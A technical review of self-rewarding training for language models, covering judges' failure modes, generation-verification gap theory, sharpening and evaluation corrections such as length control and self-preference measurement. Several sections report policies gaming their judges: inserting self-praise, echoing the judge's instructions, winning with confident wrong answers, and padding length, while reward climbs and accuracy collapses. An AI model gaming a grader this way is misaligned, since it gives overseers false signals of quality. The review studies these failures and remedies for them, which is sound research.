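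Freezing the judge does not prevent this decline. Accuracy also peaked and then declined when Rentschler and Roberts used frozen copies of two other small models, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, as judges.

Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the current model and three frozen models from other developers. This made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found solutions that most of the judges wrongly accepted. The judges evidently shared a tendency to accept confident assertions.

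Giving the judge a small number of correct answers did work. Rentschler and Roberts added the correct answer to the judge's prompt for a random share of the problems and asked the same question. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly at 1%. On a training set the size of GSM8K's, which has about 7,500 problems, 1% is 75 correct answers.

It is surprising that so few known answers are enough, because one would expect the policy to keep using a persuasive phrase that earns a reward on 99 problems and fails on one. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

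Using the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes" as the reward may be part of the explanation. Once the policy has learned to exploit the judge, nearly every answer gets a high probability, say 0.99 for one and 0.97 for another, so their rewards differ by only 0.02. When the judge is given the true answer, it might assign 0.9 to a correct solution and 0.001 to a wrong one, a difference in reward of 6.8. A single problem with a known answer could then move the policy over 300 times as much as a problem without one. If this is right, the result depends on not dividing by the standard deviation, which would make both differences the same size. Standard GRPO does divide by it, so having known answers for 1% of the problems may not be enough there.

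### Self-praise and ways to stop it

The same behaviour appeared in a much larger project, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained models to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A language model judged each prediction on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The policy began to insert praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both changes raised the scores without making the predictions more accurate.

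The team used three remedies:

- For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and returns a strict pass or fail. Praise has no effect on this part of the reward.
- The judge's instructions separate content that has only one right value from content that can vary. The judge marks fixed content by exact match, so praise there earns nothing.
- A parser extracts the prediction itself before judging, so the judge never reads the policy's reasoning or any compliments in it.

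The team says these remedies were effective but does not give separate results for each. The last one is easy enough to use in any self-judging run, although it can't remove praise inside the answer. It also hinders judges that need to read the reasoning to find a mistake, as Rentschler and Roberts' judge presumably did.

Another approach is to add the model's judgment to a correctness check instead of replacing the check. *AudioRSI* (2026) does this for a model that reasons about sound recordings. A copy of the policy's weights compares the answers in a group two at a time. Each answer's self-critique reward is the share of comparisons it wins, and the total reward is

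$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\, R_{\text{self-critique}}.$$

The added term is most useful when every answer in the group is correct. The outcome rewards are then equal and provide no training signal, but the comparisons can still favour the answer with the best reasoning.

The value of $\alpha$ determines how much the judge's comparisons can offset the correctness reward, and *AudioRSI* sets it to 1. If a correct answer earns an outcome reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a wrong answer that wins every comparison gets a total of 1, the same as a correct answer that loses every comparison. With any $\alpha$ below 1, every correct answer would score higher than every wrong one, and the judge could only change the order among correct answers and among wrong ones.

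### Answers that no program can check

Self-judging would be most valuable for tasks such as giving medical advice, where a program can't check the final answer. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with its own list of criteria, and a frozen copy of the starting model judged whether the answer met each one.

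These criteria make judging much easier. It is simpler to check whether an answer to a question about chest pain tells the reader to call an ambulance than to decide whether the answer is good. But the criteria also contain a lot of information about what a good answer looks like, and that information comes from the dataset rather than the model, even though the model does the judging.

Zhang and colleagues also change how the reward is spread over the answer. A single score for a long answer credits its best and worst sentences equally. Their method, Grad2Reward, measures how strongly each token influenced the judge's verdict. It takes the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and multiplies the two:

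$$b_t = g_t^{\top} e_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{e^{\,b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,b_k/\tau}}\; r.$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient, $r$ is the reward for the whole answer, and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the shares are. If an answer with a reward of 1 had three tokens with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, those would be their rewards. Each token's credit is the sum of its own reward and all later ones, which gives 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1. Tokens after the passage that earned the judge's reward therefore get little credit.

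Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, compared with 65.9 for ordinary GRPO and 67.0 for RuscaRL, a method that also uses the criteria to guide the policy's search for answers. The smallest Qwen model scored 55.0 on the same questions, compared with 53.9 for RuscaRL, and beat it by 3.8 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, graded these tests, so the gains do not appear only in the training judge's own scores. However, the comparisons test how to distribute the reward and do not show how much a larger judge would have improved the results during training.

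A possible drawback of Grad2Reward is that if a stock phrase sways the judge, the method will trace the verdict to that phrase and reward it more precisely than a single score would. Rubric criteria that require specific facts should reduce this risk, because a confident tone alone does not meet them.

### When the judge's opinion is not enough

In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested self-judging on questions about people. They trained Qwen3.5-9B without the correct labels, and one of the seven baselines for a new method used the policy as its own judge. The questions in IntentQA are about why people in videos act as they do, those in MOSEI are about a speaker's sentiment, and those in UR-FUNNY are about whether a remark is meant to be funny. PrefEval tests whether a reply respects preferences the user has stated.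 The scores are averages over three runs.

| Test | Before training | Policy as its own judge | Comparative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentQA | 55.25 | 57.33 | 58.48 |
| MOSEI | 64.86 | 67.35 | 70.93 |
| UR-FUNNY | 63.11 | 60.44 | 69.46 |
| PrefEval | 44.72 | 46.73 | 75.38 |

Self-judging raised three scores by 2 to 2.5 points and lowered the humour score by 2.7. A model that mistakes sarcasm for praise when it answers will probably make the same mistake when it grades, and training then makes the mistake more frequent. A baseline that rewarded agreement among the model's answers lowered the humour score by 3.25 points.

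The new method asks the model narrower questions. Suppose one answer takes "Nice job" as praise and another takes it as sarcasm. A frozen copy of the starting model writes tests that would separate the two, such as whether the speaker's tone matches the words, and then checks the recording against each test. An answer's score is

$$V = \frac{\text{supporting tests passed}}{\text{all supporting tests}} - \frac{\text{opposing tests passed}}{\text{all opposing tests}}.$$

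If three of four tests for sarcasm pass and one of four tests for praise passes, sarcasm scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and praise scores −0.5. Every answer that means sarcasm gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Unlike in a majority vote, a mistake doesn't gain from being common, because identical answers count once. The frozen copy can also leave a test undecided if the recording is inconclusive.

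Both the tests and the checks come from the model's starting weights, so the improvement over plain self-judging can't come from a stronger model. This improvement suggests that the starting model contained information that its overall verdicts didn't reflect. Ong and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, so the very large gain on PrefEval should be independently replicated before anyone relies on its size. Two baselines that graded answers against explicit criteria also gained over 11 points on PrefEval, which makes it more plausible that how the judge is prompted matters a great deal there.

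### What a better judge adds

In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model grades a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, so the policy does not judge itself. The experiment is still useful here because it includes two controls that most self-judging experiments lack, a random reward and a reward based on the answer key. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps on competition mathematics, changed only the reward between runs, and tested each policy on the 500 problems in MATH500.

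| Reward | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Judge read from its token probabilities | 75.5 |
| Calibrated judge on the same 27B backbone | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

The random reward added almost nothing, so most of the gains from the other rewards come from the information in them. Training with the ordinary judge produced about two thirds of the improvement over random rewards that the answer key did. Training with the calibrated judge produced nearly all of it, but its 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to +3.1). Each policy was trained only once, and two tests of the same checkpoint differed by almost a point. Agnihotri and Kapoor also work for the company that makes the calibrated judge.

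A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor start from a model with an extra component trained to choose between options, ask it each question with the options in both orders, and average the results. They then adjust the probability $p$ with

$$r = \sigma\!\left(1.036\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} - 0.556\right),$$

which turns 0.80 into about 0.71. They fitted the two numbers to 1,024 answers labelled as right or wrong, so this judge too depends on outside labels, even though it never sees the answers to the training problems.

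This adjustment changes only how far apart the rewards are. It can't correct a wrong ranking, because a higher $p$ always gives a higher $r$. The calibrated judge ranked answers somewhat better because of the extra component. When only one of eight answers was correct, it put that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. Better ranking had limited room to help, because in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong.

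The calibrated judge showed no sign of the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. This is encouraging, but the run was short, and a small policy may have more difficulty exploiting errors in the judgments of a model 16 times its size than in its own.

The judge did worse on hard problems. In a separate training run on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1% with the judge's rewards and 75.3% with the answer key's, a difference that could be chance. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, although only 17% were. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key gives 1 and 0. A self-judge is likely to have more trouble, since the problems its policy fails are often the ones it can't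 check.

### Laboratories that let a model grade itself

Some developers have reported using a production model's own judgments in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the fullest account. Kimi K2 learned from automatic checks on mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable results. For tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, it wrote several answers and ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

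The ranking used three kinds of written criteria. Core criteria describe the values Moonshot wants its assistant to have, prescriptive criteria are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria can be mandatory, but K2 otherwise sets the weight of each one.

K2's training minimizes a different loss from GRPO's, though it also compares each answer with its group's average $\bar r$. For each answer, the loss is

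$$\left(r - \bar r - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{2},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answer and $\tau$ controls how far the new policy may move. The loss is zero when the answer's probability has changed by a factor of $e^{(r-\bar r)/\tau}$. This matches the form of the best policy in the derivation of DPO, with the group average in place of the constant that Rafailov and colleagues had to cancel.

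Before reinforcement learning began, Moonshot trained K2 to judge on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the company kept updating the judge on K2's answers to problems with checkable results. The judge therefore changes during training, but true outcomes keep correcting it. A penalty for exceeding a length limit also limits how much K2 can raise its score by writing longer answers, one of the most common ways to get a higher score from a judge.

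Moonshot expects that training the judge on checkable problems will also improve its judgments on subjective ones. This is plausible for skills such as noticing a contradiction or an ignored instruction, but it is less obvious that learning to spot a failed program helps with judging a poem. The account of the method credits it with broad improvements but includes no comparison that isolates the effect of the self-critique reward or of the updates to the judge.

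The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) more briefly describes a similar practice, in which DeepSeek used V3, with voting over several judgments, to provide feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions. V3 scored 87.0 on RewardBench, about level with the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested, and 89.6 when it took the majority of six judgments. Voting raised the reasoning score most, from 84.3 to 89.2, and left the ordinary chat score unchanged at 96.9. These scores do not measure how well V3 judged its own answers as they changed during training.

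According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 (2026) replaces separate numerical reward models with the policy itself, which grades answers using written criteria. They describe Kimi K3 (2026) as using a judge that writes its own criteria and ranks answers in a tournament of paired comparisons, but they don't say whether that judge is K3 itself. They note that neither model's developer has reported whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

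## When training on one's own judgments can help, in theory

After the seed stage, a self-rewarding loop receives no outside information about which answers are good. New prompts supply questions, but the model generates the answers, scores and preference pairs itself. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that this process cannot add knowledge the model's weights lack, so any gain must come from knowledge they already contain.

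The usual explanation is that a model may recognize a good answer more reliably than it produces one. It could then write 50 answers, grade them and return the best, but writing 50 answers takes 50 times as much computation as writing one. Training on the graded answers makes the model's first answer more like the best of the 50. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, therefore describe the gain as saving computation when the model answers, rather than giving it new information.

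Checking a Sudoku solution is easier than finding one. Language models have a similar asymmetry. Finding the probability of a given answer only requires multiplying its token probabilities, but finding the most likely of all possible answers is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in the worst case.

### Measuring the generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this idea into a quantity that one can measure, the generation-verification gap:

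$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f \text{ filtered by } g\big) - J(f).$$

Here $J$ is average quality (such as the share of correct answers), $f$ is the model that answers, and $g$ is the model that judges. In self-rewarding training, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 50 of 100 attempts, and its judge accepts 40 of the correct solutions and 20 of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted solutions are correct, compared with half of all attempts, so the gap is 16.7 percentage points. If the judge accepted 40 correct and 40 wrong solutions, the gap would be zero, even though the judge would still accept 80% of the correct ones. The relative gap is the gap divided by the room for improvement, which is 50 points here, so it equals one third.

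A round of training should improve the model by at least the gap, minus whatever the training fails to copy from the filtered answers.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models that had only been pretrained, because post-training could have confounded the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. The table gives results in percentage points for GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, when the models judged answers by writing whether they were right or wrong. The relative gap is the average of the per-problem values.

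| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 3.6 | 21.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 |

The last row shows the base model that Yuan and colleagues used. Its gap is positive but modest, at least on mathematics and before the model was trained to judge.

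Song and colleagues report that, with suitable judging methods, the relative gap rises steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. This is broadly true, with exceptions. With written scores from 1 to 10, the relative gap was 5.5 for Qwen-1.5 7B and 6.9 for the smaller 4B model.

They also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, but the written verdicts support this better than the other results do. Qwen-2 0.5B had a gap of 4.6 points when the score was the probability of the word "Correct" and the filter kept the highest-scoring answers to each problem. With a fixed cutoff of 0.8 on the same score, the gap was −6.6 points. A small model's judgments can therefore contain useful information, but filtering with a poor cutoff can still do harm.

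### Tasks with no gap

On Natural Questions, the test of factual recall, no model's gap reached one point. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of the questions correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. A model that can't name a book's author is unlikely to judge correctly whether a given name is right. This test used only the probability of "Correct", so judging with written reasoning might do somewhat better.

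Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles and found almost no gap for most models. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7B model stayed at about 2%. Sudoku should be the ideal case because solutions are easy to check in principle, but that doesn't help a model that can't do the check. Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked sudoku grids.

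The gap also depends on how good the answers are. When Song and colleagues paired different models, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger policy narrowed it, because a stronger policy's mistakes are harder to spot. A self-rewarding loop is meant to improve both at once, so its gap could widen or narrow.

In practice, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K for Qwen-1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, at a similar rate for all of them. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, because its rare correct solutions were disappearing. Filtering solutions by the true answers prevented this loss, but using the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge did not, since it too accepted some wrong answers.

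For the two smaller models, accuracy after the first round rose by more than the gap predicted. Song and colleagues traced the excess to formatting. The trained models more often gave their final answer in the form the benchmark required. In a study that reports only accuracy before and after training, this would look like better reasoning.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call any training that shifts a model towards the answers it rates highest "sharpening". Their theory uses the simplest possible self-reward, the log-probability of the answer under the starting model:

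$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The effect follows from the formula behind DPO, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting this reward gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, training squares each answer's probability and then rescales the results to add up to one. If three answers start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and the new probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 11 instead of 2, and the first answer's probability rises above 0.99.

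The order of the answers never changes. If the first answer is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 66%. If the second is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to 24%, then to 11% after a second round that starts from the new probabilities, as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

The formula applies to complete texts rather than final answers, so it can reduce the share of a majority answer that is worded in several ways. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in one fixed wording 40% of the time and the right answer in three different wordings, each 20% of the time. Voting on final answers would favour the right answer, which has a 60% majority. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.16 for the wrong text and 0.04 for each right one, so after normalising, the right answer's share drops to 43%.

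### How well log-probability picks answers

Huang and colleagues first tested this reward without training. Seven models each generated 50 answers to every question in six sets, covering mathematics, logic and college science, and the researchers selected the one with the highest probability under the model. The selected answers were always more accurate on average than a random sample. Compared with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, this method improved accuracy for every model on at least one task, but not on all tasks.

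Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. Some models were too weak on the task for their probabilities to be useful. In other cases, the most likely answers were short, because every extra token lowers the total probability. These answers left out reasoning the model needed. Dividing the log-probability by length, or taking a majority vote, generally gave larger gains.

Fine-tuning on the selected answers preserved some of the benefit. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% relative to its greedy answers on the MATH competition problems, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are favourable because Huang and colleagues chose model and task combinations that had already done well without training, and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

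A loop can only select answers it samples. Huang and colleagues measure this limit with a coverage coefficient, which is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If p is 1 in 1,000 for every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the coefficient. Methods that explore unusual answers can avoid this growth, but only under further assumptions about the model.

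### Guarantees for repeated rounds

Huang and colleagues analysed a single round of training. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to $T$ rounds, with each round's model supplying the next round's reward and reference. They assume the following:

- The reward is the current model's log-probability.
- Each round uses $n$ prompts with two sampled answers each, and fits the new model to the difference between the two rewards.
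- The class of models being trained contains the exact optimum.
- On every prompt and in every round, the likeliest answer has a probability of at least $c$ and beats the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ in log-probability.
- The coefficient $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Write $y_T^*(x)$ for the final model's likeliest answer to prompt $x$, and $\kappa_0$ for the starting model's coverage coefficient. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

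$$P_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}, \qquad B_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}.$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model is not confident in its top answer. On the right, only $B_T$ contains $\kappa_0$, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail at a rate of about $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$ in hard cases. They conclude that repeated rounds of training overcome a poor initial model.

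The bound supports that conclusion less than it seems to. If $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and $\kappa_0 = 100$, then $A$ is 10, while $B_T$ is 10 after one round, about 3 after two and 0.9 after three. Their sum falls from 20 to 10.9 and can never go below 10.

Because $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. So $B_T$ is never larger than $A$, and removing it completely can at most halve the bound. A poor starting model still loosens the bound through $c$, however many rounds follow.

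The bound is uninformative for long answers. If each of an answer's 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Ignoring $\gamma$ and $\delta$, a $c$ that small keeps the bound above 1 until each round has more than a billion prompts.

The condition on $\beta$ also implies very aggressive training. For 10,000 prompts, $\beta$ would be about 0.01, which raises probabilities to the power of 101. An answer that starts out 10% more likely than its rival would end the round about 15,000 times as likely.

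Most importantly, the guarantee concerns the model's confidence, not whether its answers are correct. A model that answered 0 to every question, as some did after long training on majority votes, would fully satisfy it. Fu and colleagues report no new experiments, but they point to earlier studies, including the original one, in which gains came early and then levelled off. Many other explanations would fit the same pattern.

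### Why the guarantees don't cover written verdicts

Yuan and colleagues' judge generates a score for each answer, and more probable answers need not get higher scores. Suppose answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 receive scores of 2, 4 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17. The judge's scores make the second answer the most probable, which the log-probability reward could never do.

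A written verdict can therefore correct the wrong answer a model gives most often, but it can also overturn a correct one. The proof by Fu and colleagues assumes that the reward and the model's confidence are the same quantity, so it covers neither case. Huang and colleagues note that their general definition of sharpening allows for a judge's score, but they did not test one.

The original method also trains differently, keeping only the order of the best and worst of four answers, whereas the theory fits the size of the difference between two random ones. CREAM's implicit reward is closer to the theory, but it subtracts the starting model's log-probability, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it either.

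### What CREAM's convergence theorem proves

Wang and colleagues introduce CREAM, which softens preference labels when successive models disagree. Before adding the soft labels, they prove that the DPO loss converges in the plain loop. They treat each round as two steps. The first keeps the model fixed and picks the label for each pair that gives the lowest loss. The second keeps the labels fixed and trains the model to lower the loss further. Neither step can raise the loss, and the loss can't fall below zero, so it must converge.

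If answer A is labelled better than answer B, but the model's implicit reward is 0.5 higher for B, the loss is 0.97. Reversing the label lowers the loss to 0.47, whichever answer is really better. Training on the reversed label then widens the margin in favour of B, which makes the next labelling step even less likely to change the label. The loop could therefore converge just as smoothly with every preference backwards as with every preference correct.

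The proof also doesn't account for the new answers the model writes in each round. The loss is averaged over different pairs each time, but the proof compares losses between rounds as if the pairs had stayed the same. It also assumes that each round's training reaches a minimum, which may not exist, because the plain DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Even if both assumptions are granted, the theorem shows only that the loss settles, not that the model's weights or accuracy do. In Wang and colleagues' longest test, the plain loop's accuracy fell in every round after the first.

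### What to check before a run

The gap is the most useful quantity to measure, using prompts with known answers and the judge prompt that the loop will use. It is the difference between the quality of the answers the judge prefers and the average quality of all sampled answers, calculated for each prompt and then averaged across prompts. Pooling all the prompts first can mislead, because a judge that accepted every answer to easy problems and none to hard ones would raise the pooled accuracy without distinguishing between answers to the same problem.

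Each kind of task needs its own measurement, and the cutoff for accepting an answer also needs testing. Song and colleagues found that the best cutoff for a given task was similar across most models, so a smaller model can provide a first estimate with less compute, but they warn against using the same cutoff for another task. They also found that accepting only answers that passed several different checks usually widened the gap. For Qwen-2 72B on GSM8K, three checks produced gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately and 3.7 points when combined.

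The sampled answers must also include a good one. If the model produces a good answer once in 100 attempts, sampling four answers per prompt will yield one on only about 4% of prompts. Drawing more samples helps if the judge scores the good answer above the others.

When rewards are based on probability or votes, it is useful to count the prompts on which the model's most likely answer is wrong but a correct one appears among the samples. A good judge could help on these prompts, but sharpening will do harm. If they are common and the judge's gap on them is close to zero, neither changing $\beta$ nor running more rounds will supply the missing information.

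## Checking that the gains are real and deciding when to stop

A gap measured before training suggests that a self-rewarding run could help, but checking whether it did requires measurements that the loop doesn't produce.

A rise in the model's average score for its own answers doesn't show that the answers have improved. Suppose M1 gives its own answers an average of 3.8 and M2 gives its own 4.3. M2's answers may be better, or M2 may score the same answers higher than M1 would, as happened in Meta-Rewarding. Having M1 grade both sets rules out the second explanation. But M2 learned from M1's preferences, so M1 should score M2's answers higher even if M2 has only learned M1's mistakes. Freezing the judge has the same limitation, and in Rentschler and Roberts' long runs the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. Training loss doesn't show progress either, because it falls just as smoothly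 when the labels are wrong.

### A second model as examiner

Most of the evidence for self-rewarding methods in chat comes from scores given by a separate model, usually a version of GPT-4. That model may share the judge's bias toward long answers or lists, since developers train chat models on similar text and similar human preferences.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much such preferences can change a score without any training. They asked models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, win rates ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% for GPT-4 Turbo itself and from 9.2% to 24.4% for Claude 2.1. AlpacaEval's designers originally didn't correct for length because people showed a similar bias in the data they analysed. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, developers could gain far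 more from that bias than the designers had expected.

An examiner can have high average agreement with people and still be unsafe to use. Two judges could each agree with people 80% of the time but be wrong about quite different answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that three preferred longer answers, while the fourth, Skywork, did not. It therefore makes sense to use examiners from more than one developer and to check what kinds of answer each one overrates.

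### How the length-controlled win rate works

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the examiner's verdicts on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(a + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + b\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, with standard deviation $s$. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects the verdict, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard prompt $x$ is for the baseline, and $b$ measures how strongly that difficulty affects the comparison. Because tanh levels off, making an already long answer longer has little further effect.

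After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the prompts:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{805}\sum_x \sigma(a + b\,\gamma_x).$$

Suppose for one prompt $a + b\gamma_x = -0.5$ and $\phi = 1$, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the regression predicts a 56% chance of winning, compared with 38% without the length term.

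Across 38 models, this correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. It also narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range in the prompting test to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 2.1 still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%, but part of that spread may reflect real differences in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

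The original method's best-known result is M3's uncorrected win rate of 20.44%, which put it ahead of Claude 2 and one of the 2023 versions of GPT-4. With length control, Dubois and colleagues report 28.2% for Claude 2 and 30.2% for that version of GPT-4, because both wrote short answers. Two other systems with answers about as long as M3's lost 3.5 and 4.9 points with length control. M3 would have had to gain almost eight points to stay ahead of Claude 2, so its lead very probably came from length.

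### What length control leaves uncorrected

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts on which the model wrote more with prompts on which it wrote less. If training has made every answer much longer by a similar amount, the regression can hardly separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage. Dubois and colleagues also shrink $\phi$ towards zero. Otherwise, someone could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. This trick raised one GPT-4 score from 3.7% to 25.9%, and shrinking $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%. However, the shrinkage may make the correction too small for a self-rewarding model whose answers have all become much longer.

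A developer can also raise the length-controlled win rate by choosing a favorable answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the requested length moved one model's rate from 23% to 29%. That six-point difference is larger than Meta-Rewarding's four-point lead over ordinary self-rewarding. Small differences in length-controlled win rate are therefore most convincing when the two models write answers of similar length.

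The correction covers only length, so the score is still affected by any preference the examiner has for lists, a confident tone or its own style, and by any factual errors it misses. Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression could include other features, but someone has to suspect a bias before they can add a feature for it.

### Telling favouritism from better answers

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs by others. It matters most when the trained model, or a closely related one, compares the trained model's answers with another model's. In the original training loop, one model writes all four answers to a prompt, so the judge can't favor its own answers over another model's. It may still prefer the answer closest to its usual style.

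A judge that often prefers its own answers may simply write better ones, or it may be lenient in general. In one of Dubois and colleagues' tests, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. But Mistral Large also gave three other models an average of 6.9 points more than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only about six of the 12.8 extra points it gave itself look like favouritism.

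To measure self-preference, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, take the win rate a model gives its own answers and subtract an estimate of the true win rate, obtained by majority vote among three other models. This vote matched human choices on 74 of 100 test pairs. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, below the 54.5% the three outside models gave them, so it showed no self-preference by this measure. The excess was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are fairer to other models' answers.

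A judge that guesses, however, picks its own answer about 50% of the time against any rival. If its true win rate is 8%, the excess is 42 points even without favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) correct for this. They take cases where the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's and measure the probability that the judge votes for itself. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's losing answer to the same question, measure the probability that the judge votes for that answer, and count only the difference as self-preference.

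| Judge | Test | Vote for its own losing answer (%) | Excess over other models' losing answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 |

The half-billion-parameter model was evidently guessing. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. The remainder was concentrated in larger models, the opposite of the pattern Chen and colleagues found. Both patterns can be true, because a large model produces fewer losing answers. If 10% of its answers should lose and self-preference raises their win rate by 20 points, its overall win rate rises by only two points. The MATH500 figure for the largest Qwen model is also based on only 20 cases.

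Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measure how often a judge picks its own answer over another of equal quality, and subtract a baseline taken from comparisons that don't include the judge's answers. They count two answers as equal if two strong models scored them within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Among 20 models, more capable models were not reliably less biased. This definition of equal quality is rather optimistic, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer. Three human experts, judging cases chosen to be difficult, agreed with the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal about 80% of the time.

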